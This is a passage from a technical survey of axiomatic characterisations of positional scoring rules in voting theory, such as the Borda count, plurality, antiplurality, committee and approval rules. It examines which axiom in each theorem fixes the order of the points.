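- 6 bcad, 12 bcda, 6 bdca;
- 7 cabd, 6 cadb, 12 cdab;
- 14 dabc, 6 dbca, 6 dcab.

| Candidate | Top 1 of four | Top 2 of four | Top 3 of four | Top 1 without b | Top 2 without b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 27 | 54 | 78 | 27 | 60 |
| d | 26 | 53 | 77 | 32 | 71 |
| c | 25 | 49 | 76 | 43 | 73 |
| b | 24 | 48 | 75 | – | – |

With all four candidates, every non-constant ordered vector gives the ranking a, d, c, b, because each count falls from one row to the next. If b withdraws and nobody changes their mind about the others, the counts run the other way, and every non-constant ordered vector gives c, d, a. Of the 24 voters who had b first, 18 had c second and six had d second, but none had a second. (Kamwa and Merlin print 33 first places for d after the withdrawal, but their ballots give 32.)

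Connecting the two rankings requires matching the points for four candidates with those for three. If the three-candidate points are (u, v, 0), a candidate's points can be added up over the three subsets of three that include it. A voter who ranks the candidate first among all four adds 3u to this sum. A voter who ranks it second adds u + 2v, because it moves up to first place only when the candidate above it is missing. A third place adds 2v, and a last place adds zero. As Kamwa and Merlin report, Donald Saari proved that these sums are exactly the four-candidate points under which a candidate that comes first in every subset of three can never come last among all four. Starting from the Borda count, the sums are (3, 2, 1, 0) after rescaling, which is the Borda count again, but starting from plurality they are (3, 1, 0, 0), which is not plurality. Even the Borda count allows the reversal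 in the example with 102 voters.

The table compares the conditions, with results for rules on three alternatives.

| Condition | What it requires of the points | Plurality | Antiplurality | (2, 0, 1) | (3, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings: monotonicity, unanimity, extra voters | non-increasing | yes | yes | no | no |
| Rankings: the strict version of any of these | strictly decreasing | no | no | no | no |
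| Winners: monotonicity, participation | non-increasing | yes | yes | no | no |
| Winners: strict responsiveness | strictly decreasing | no | no | no | no |
| Winners: faithfulness | s1 above every other entry | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Winners: Pareto-optimality | if non-increasing: no flat step, or the first one below the average | yes | no | no | yes |
| Winners: a majority's last choice never wins | if non-increasing: average at least halfway between s1 and sm | no | yes | no | no |

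## The order of the points in later characterisations

According to Merlin, most characterisations of particular voting rules after Smith and Young kept the conditions that single out the scoring rules, added one or two others, and showed by example that only the intended rule meets them all. The added conditions must determine both the relative size of the gaps between positions and their sign. We can find which condition determines the sign in a given theorem by removing a condition and checking which other rules satisfy the rest.

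### The Borda count

In 1974 Young characterised the Borda count for winner sets by neutrality, consistency, faithfulness and *cancellation*. Cancellation requires that all alternatives win whenever every head-to-head vote is a tie.

Cancellation fixes the relative size of the gaps. With three alternatives, let one voter cast abc and another cba. Every pair ties at one vote each, so all three alternatives must win. Since a and c have s1 + s3 points each and b has 2s2, this requires s1 − s2 = s2 − s3. With four alternatives, take the ballots abcd, cbad, dacb and dbca. Every head-to-head vote ends 2 to 2, and the totals are

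- s1 + s2 + s3 + s4 for a,
- 3s2 + s4 for b,
- s1 + 3s3 for c,
- 2s1 + 2s4 for d.

Setting the total scores of a and b equal gives s1 + s3 = 2s2, and doing the same for a and c gives s2 + s4 = 2s3, so the three gaps between neighbouring scores are equal. Longer ballots need one such electorate for every three neighbouring positions. Two of its ballots rank a, b and c in those positions, as abc and cba. The other two rank them as acb and bca, and the alternatives above and below the trio switch sides and reverse their order.

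If the gaps between successive scores are equal, the rule must be the Borda count, the reversed Borda count or the constant rule. All three satisfy neutrality, consistency and cancellation, but only the Borda count satisfies faithfulness. When a single voter casts abc, the reversed Borda count elects c and the constant rule elects all three candidates.

Young's list omits anonymity and continuity because cancellation makes them unnecessary. Suppose two disjoint electorates V and W have the same majority margins, and let R be a third electorate that casts V's ballots reversed. Every pair ties in V ∪ R and in R ∪ W, so by cancellation all candidates win in both. By consistency, the winners in V ∪ R ∪ W are then the same as in V and in W. The winners therefore depend only on the margins, not on who casts which ballot. Continuity isn't needed because the equal-gap argument also applies to points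 with infinitesimal parts. Every vector in a chain must have equal gaps, so none after the first non-constant one can break a tie.

Shmuel Nitzan and Ariel Rubinstein proved a version for collective rankings in 1981, replacing faithfulness with strict monotonicity. The strictness matters because the constant rule satisfies the weak form. In the survey by Chebotarev and Shamis, most other characterisations of the Borda count also include a condition that favours higher positions. Gärdenfors (1973) used a weak Pareto principle, Fine and Fine used monotonicity, and Debord (1992) used faithfulness for a rule that elects a fixed number of alternatives.

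### Never electing a Condorcet loser

A *Condorcet loser* is an alternative that loses every head-to-head vote. Merlin credits Smith, and Fishburn and Gehrlein (1976), with the theorem that, among scoring rules with a single point vector, only the Borda count never elects a Condorcet loser.

This theorem does not require the points to be ordered. For any vector whose gaps are not all equal, the previous argument gives an electorate in which every pair of alternatives ties head-to-head but the point totals differ. Let x have the highest total. Combining one copy of this electorate for each relabelling of the other alternatives keeps every pair tied and gives x the same positive lead over each rival. If we copy the result until this lead is large enough and then add one voter who puts x last, x loses every head-to-head vote by one ballot but still has the most points.

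With the vector (0, 1, 0), three voters are enough to elect a candidate who loses every pairwise contest. If their ballots are abc, cba and acb, b loses to both a and c by 2 to 1, but wins with two points, against one for c and none for a.

That leaves the vectors with equal gaps. When there is only one voter, that voter's last choice is a Condorcet loser, and both the reversed Borda count and the constant rule elect it. The Borda count never elects a Condorcet loser, because a Condorcet loser's Borda total is always below average, by the same argument that shows a Condorcet winner's is always above it. The same holds for the Borda count with ties broken by any other vector, so the theorem needs the restriction to a single vector.

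The guarantee is modest. Merlin notes that under the Borda count a Condorcet loser can still finish second and a Condorcet winner next to last.

### Plurality and antiplurality

*Bottom invariance* requires that a winner still win after a voter reorders the alternatives below it, and *top invariance* requires the same for the alternatives above it. In Merlin's presentation, anonymity, neutrality, consistency and monotonicity characterise plurality when combined with bottom invariance (Merlin and Naeve, 1999) and antiplurality when combined with top invariance (Barberà and Dutta, 1982).

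Bottom invariance leaves three scoring rules: plurality, its reverse (0, 1, ..., 1), and the constant rule. Suppose there is one voter for each possible ballot, so that all alternatives win, and a voter who ranks a first then exchanges b and c further down. Since a's total does not change, a still wins only if neither b nor c gains. All positions below the first must therefore earn the same number of points. The same argument, with two alternatives exchanged above a last-placed a, shows that top invariance leaves antiplurality, its reverse (0, ..., 0, 1), and the constant rule.

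Monotonicity excludes the two reversed rules. Under (0, 1, ..., 1), a winner loses a point when a voter raises it to first place, and under (0, ..., 0, 1), it loses a point when a voter raises it from last place. But monotonicity does not exclude the constant rule, which satisfies every condition in both theorems. Both theorems are therefore false as printed in Merlin's survey, with the constant rule as the only counterexample. They become true if some electorate is also required not to elect every candidate.

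Endriss and Fioravanti (2024), in *Voting with Partial Orders*, describe the monotonicity condition in these two theorems differently, as requiring that a winner become the *only* winner when a voter raises it. That would exclude the constant rule, but also plurality and antiplurality. With one voter for each possible ballot, all the alternatives tie under both rules. They still tie under plurality if a voter moves *a* from third place to second, and under antiplurality if a voter moves *a* from second place to first.

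Two later theorems avoid the problem by including a condition on elections with a single voter. Sekiguchi (2012) characterised plurality by anonymity, neutrality, consistency, faithfulness and a tops-only condition, under which the outcome depends only on the voters' first choices. Kurihara (2018) did the same for antiplurality with a bottoms-only condition and *averseness*, which requires that a lone voter's last choice not win. Without faithfulness or averseness, each theorem would also admit the reversed rule and the constant rule, as before.

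Other characterisations of plurality use one condition to fix both the gaps between scores and their sign. Richelson's, which Ching later sharpened, adds only *reduction* to anonymity, neutrality and consistency. Reduction means that removing an alternative leaves the winners unchanged if every voter ranks it below the same other alternative. For a lone voter who casts abc, one can remove c and then b, so a must win alone. Reduction therefore implies faithfulness. It also gives the lower positions equal scores. If two voters cast acb and cba, both prefer c to b, so b can be removed, and a and c then tie. Hence s1 + s3 = s1 + s2, so s2 = s3.

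Lepelley's theorem uses anonymity, neutrality, consistency, continuity and the condition that an alternative with more than half of the first places wins. Suppose k + 1 voters rank a first and b in position i, and k voters rank b first and a in position j. Alternative a has the majority, and its lead over b is

s1 − sᵢ + k(sⱼ − sᵢ).

If sⱼ were smaller than sᵢ, this would be negative for large k. Exchanging i and j excludes the opposite inequality, so all positions below the first earn the same points, and the remaining term requires s₁ ≥ sᵢ. The constant rule is excluded only if the majority's favourite must win alone. Merlin writes that the rule "selects" this alternative, which does not settle whether a shared victory is enough.

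Endriss and Fioravanti give a new characterisation of plurality, which combines anonymity, neutrality, consistency, continuity and faithfulness with *T-congruity*. T-congruity requires that if x does not win, it still does not win after more voters join who do not rank it first. This condition already orders the points without faithfulness. If a position below the first earned more than some other position, new voters could put x there and the current winner in the other position until x caught up. So every position below the first must earn the minimum, which leaves only plurality and the constant rule, and faithfulness excludes the constant rule.

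| Condition | (1, 0, ..., 0) | (0, 1, ..., 1) | (1, ..., 1, 0) | (0, ..., 0, 1) | Constant rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom invariance | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Top invariance | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Monotonicity | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Faithfulness | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Averseness | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Reduction | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Majority's first choice wins alone | yes | no | no | no | no |
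| T-congruity | yes | no | no | no | yes |

### Recent theorems on the Borda count

Maskin characterises the Borda count as a social welfare function with much weaker assumptions about merging electorates. His main condition is a weaker version of Arrow's independence: the collective order of a and b must stay the same if each voter keeps both the order of a and b and the number of alternatives between them. Plurality violates even this condition. In the nine-voter example (four abc, three bca, two cba), if the two cba voters switch to bac, b is still directly above a on their ballots but overtakes a in first places.

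The theorem also assumes anonymity, neutrality, continuity, ranking consistency and positive responsiveness. *Ranking consistency*, a weaker condition than separability, requires that if several electorates produce the same strict ranking of all alternatives, the top alternative must also be top in their union. Instant runoff satisfies ranking consistency but violates separability. *Positive responsiveness* requires that if some voters switch from preferring b to preferring a, a must not fall relative to b, and must move ahead of b if the two were tied.

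Maskin first treats the case where the only ballots are abc, bca and cab. On abc and cab, a is directly above b, and on bca, b is above a with c in between. The modified independence condition therefore makes the order of a and b depend only on the share of bca ballots. When the three ballots are equally common, symmetry forces a tie, so a and b tie whenever bca has a share of one third. Positive responsiveness then puts a ahead when the share is smaller and b ahead when it is larger. This is the Borda ranking, because each bca ballot adds two points to b's lead and each of the others takes one away.

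Without positive responsiveness, the tie at one third remains, but nothing determines which side of it favours a. The reversed Borda count satisfies all the other conditions, and so does the constant rule, as Maskin notes. Other rules may also satisfy them, since ranking consistency is so weak. If we replace ranking consistency with separability, only the Borda count, its reverse and the constant rule remain. To see why, let one voter rank a first and b second, and another rank b second and a third. Now replace the second voter's ballot with one that has b first and a second. This changes neither the order of a and b on that ballot nor the number of alternatives between them, and a and b now tie by symmetry. They must therefore tie on the original ballots too, which gives s1 − s2 = s2 − s3. The same argument shows that the other steps are equal.

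Maskin states positive responsiveness only for electorates in which every voter ranks a or b first. Plurality satisfies this restricted condition but would violate one that covered all ballots. Under modified independence, the restriction does not weaken the condition, because moving a, b and everything between them to the top of each ballot does not affect the collective order of a and b.

Barberà and Bossert (2025), in *A Characterization of Black's Voting Rule*, keep the set of voters fixed and vary the set of candidates, so they cannot use conditions on merging electorates. They start from electorates in which all voters who rank other candidates between a and b prefer the same one of the two, because majority rule and the Borda count are easy to compare there. In these electorates, a's total is one for each voter who prefers a to b, plus one for each candidate ranked between them on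 that voter's ballot, and b's total is defined in the same way. Their *quasi-majoritarianism* axiom requires that a finish at least as high as b exactly when a's total is at least as large as b's.

The nine-voter example qualifies, because only the three bca voters rank a candidate between a and b, and all three prefer b. The four voters who prefer a rank b immediately below, which gives a sum of 4. The five who prefer b give a sum of 8, because three of them rank c between b and a. The difference of 4 equals b's Borda lead, 12 points to 8.

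A further axiom extends the comparison to all other electorates. The direction of the points cannot be separated out as its own condition here, because it is part of the quasi-majoritarianism axiom. If "at least" were changed to "at most", the axiom would describe the reversed Borda count. Barberà and Bossert also characterise Duncan Black's rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winners otherwise.

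### Votes that are not rankings

All the theorems so far assume that a ballot is a ranking, or at least that it has a top and a bottom. Myerson wanted a theorem that also covers approval voting, in which a voter marks any number of alternatives as acceptable. Two voters with the same ranking can reasonably cast different approval ballots. For example, a voter who assigns utilities 1, 0.1 and 0 to three alternatives may approve only the favourite, while a voter who assigns them 1, 0.9 and 0 may approve the top two.

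Myerson allows any finite set of possible votes. The theorem's three axioms are reinforcement, overwhelming majority (the Archimedean property for winner sets) and a loose form of neutrality, which requires only that each relabelling of the alternatives has a matching relabelling of the votes. Any rule that satisfies them is a scoring rule in the sense that each vote v gives each alternative i a number of points Sᵢ(v), and the alternatives with the most points win.

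In Myerson's setting, a vote has no higher and lower positions, so the points cannot be required to follow their order. A condition such as faithfulness could be stated only after specifying which votes support which alternative, and neutrality does not specify this. For a rule that does not always elect every alternative, the proof uses neutrality only to show that any given set of alternatives is the exact set of winners in some election. It does not show which votes produce that result. The rule that always elects every alternative satisfies all three axioms, and Myerson includes it as the case where every score is zero.

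### Committees

For committees, the positions are again ordered, but only partially. *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules* defines a committee's position on a ballot as the set of its members' positions, so a committee made up of a voter's first and fourth choices has position {1, 4}. A committee scoring rule gives points to each such set and ranks the committees by total points.

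One position *dominates* another if its best member is at least as high as the other's best member, its second-best at least as high as the other's second-best, and so on. By definition, a committee scoring rule never gives a position fewer points than one it dominates. The matching axiom, *committee dominance*, requires that if one committee's position dominates another's on every ballot, the first committee finishes at least as high as the second. Committee dominance, symmetry, consistency (separability applied to committees) and continuity together characterise the committee scoring rules. For one-member committees, committee dominance is the unanimity condition of the previous section, which holds exactly when the points never increase down the ballot.

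The table shows the points for committees of two from four candidates.

| Rule | {1, 2} | {1, 3} | {1, 4} | {2, 3} | {2, 4} | {3, 4} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point if the first choice is a member | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One point for each member in the top two | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of Borda points | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Borda points of the best member only | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
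| One point if the last choice is a member | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first four rows are rules from the literature, and the fourth is the Chamberlin–Courant rule, which treats the best-placed member as the voter's representative. The last row violates committee dominance, because {1, 3} dominates {1, 4} but has a lower score. Any assignment of real numbers to the six positions satisfies the other three axioms.

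Neither {1, 4} nor {2, 3} dominates the other, so even a strict version of the order axiom would leave their order open. Of the four rules from the literature, two give {1, 4} more points and two treat them equally. A rule that gives a point for each member who is not the voter's last choice would favour {2, 3}. Which position should earn more in a committee election depends on whether the committee should contain each voter's favourite or several members whom the voter finds tolerable.

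### Approval ballots for committees

*Consistent Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules* characterises counting rules, in which a committee gets f(x, y) points from each voter who approves x of its members and y candidates in all. The axiom governing the order of the points is weak efficiency, which requires a committee W to rank at least as high as W′ if no voter approves any candidate who is in W′ but not in W.

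Weak efficiency is enough to make f non-decreasing in x. Suppose there is a single voter, who approves x members of a committee W. If one of these members is replaced with a candidate the voter does not approve, the new committee has x − 1 approved members. Its only new member has no approvals, so weak efficiency gives f(x, y) ≥ f(x − 1, y). Without this axiom, the theorem also allows rules such as f(x, y) = −x, which prefer committees with fewer approved members.

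The axiom does not compare scores for different values of y. No such comparison is needed, because adding the same constant to all scores with a given y changes every committee's total equally and does not affect the result.

The same paper characterises particular counting rules, and weak efficiency can be redundant in those characterisations. Proportional approval voting gives a committee 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/x points for each voter who approves x of its members. In the earlier example with three seats, 66 voters approve a, b and c, 33 approve only d, and one approves only e. A committee of a, b and d gets 66 × 3/2 + 33 = 132 points, while a, b and c gets 66 × 11/6 = 121. This agrees with the D'Hondt method for allocating seats to parties, which divides each party's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives seats to the largest quotients. Here these are 66, 33 and 33, so the first group gets two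 seats and the second gets one.

Proportional approval voting is the only counting rule that agrees with the D'Hondt method whenever voters divide into such parties. In the proof, weak efficiency follows from this agreement and the other axioms. Because the D'Hondt method favours parties with more supporters, the condition fixes the direction of the scores as well as their relative size, as reduction does for plurality.

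### Partially ordered ballots

Endriss and Fioravanti let voters leave some alternatives uncompared. In their example, a user who rates apps prefers Instagram to Facebook and Facebook to TikTok, prefers Gmail to Yahoo, and makes no other comparisons. Uber is then in both the top and the bottom of this ballot, since the user ranks no app above or below it.

A positional scoring rule for such ballots gives points to each place in the diagram of preferences. Ballots whose diagrams differ only in the names of the alternatives must use the same points, but ballots of different shapes may use unrelated ones. As with approval ballots, adding a constant to all the points for one shape does not change the winners. These rules are exactly the ones that satisfy anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and continuity. The proof adapts one by Kruger and Terzopoulou (2020) for a wider class of incomplete preferences.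 No axiom refers to the direction of the preferences, so a rule that gives one point to every alternative at the bottom of a ballot also satisfies them.

Plurality can be extended to these ballots in several ways. One rule gives a point to each alternative in the top, so Instagram, Gmail and Uber get one each. Another gives a top alternative as many points as there are alternatives below it, so Instagram gets two, Gmail one and Uber none. Both belong to what Endriss and Fioravanti call the Plurality Class. In this class, all alternatives outside the top of a ballot get the same score, no top alternative gets less, and at least one top alternative gets more. Endriss and Fioravanti characterise the class by adding two axioms to the four above. One is T-congruity, with "first" replaced by "in the top". The other is *partial faithfulness*, which requires that when there is only one voter, only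 alternatives from the top of that voter's ballot win.

As with complete rankings, T-congruity puts the scores in order and partial faithfulness ensures that they differ. But with incomplete ballots, removing partial faithfulness also allows rules other than the constant rule. One such rule counts first places on complete rankings and ignores all incomplete ballots. It satisfies the other five axioms, because an ignored ballot can't help a losing alternative, but if the only voter casts an incomplete ballot, every alternative wins. Partial faithfulness therefore has to exclude the constant rule separately for each shape of ballot.

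For each theorem, the table lists the condition that orders the points and the additional rules allowed without it. Where that condition also fixes the relative sizes of the gaps between points, removing it allows all scoring rules. In Lederer's theorem, the last of the ranked-ballot rows, faithfulness orders the points.

| Theorem | Outcome | Condition that orders the points | Also admitted without it |
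|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rules: Smith; Young | ranking; winners | none | – |
| Borda: Young | winners | faithfulness | reversed Borda, constant rule |
| Borda: Nitzan and Rubinstein | ranking | strict monotonicity | reversed Borda, constant rule |
| Borda: Smith; Fishburn and Gehrlein | winners | no Condorcet loser wins | all other scoring rules |
| Borda: Maskin | ranking | positive responsiveness | at least reversed Borda and the constant rule |
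| Borda: Barberà and Bossert | ranking | quasi-majoritarianism | direction is part of the axiom |
| Plurality: Richelson; Ching | winners | reduction | all other scoring rules |
| Plurality: Lepelley | winners | majority's first choice wins | all other scoring rules |
| Plurality: Merlin and Naeve | winners | monotonicity | (0, 1, ..., 1); the constant rule even with it |
| Plurality: Sekiguchi | winners | faithfulness | (0, 1, ..., 1), constant rule |
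| Antiplurality: Barberà and Dutta | winners | monotonicity | (0, ..., 0, 1); the constant rule even with it |
| Antiplurality: Kurihara | winners | averseness | (0, ..., 0, 1), constant rule |
| Positional rules: Lederer | set of rankings | faithfulness | unordered points, constant rule |
| Arbitrary votes: Myerson | winners | none possible | – |
| Committees: *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules* | ranking of committees | committee dominance | any real points for committee positions |
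| Approval ballots: *Consistent Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules* | ranking of committees | weak efficiency | scores that fall with more approved members |
| Plurality Class: Endriss and Fioravanti | winners | T-congruity | other rules that elect only top alternatives for a lone voter |
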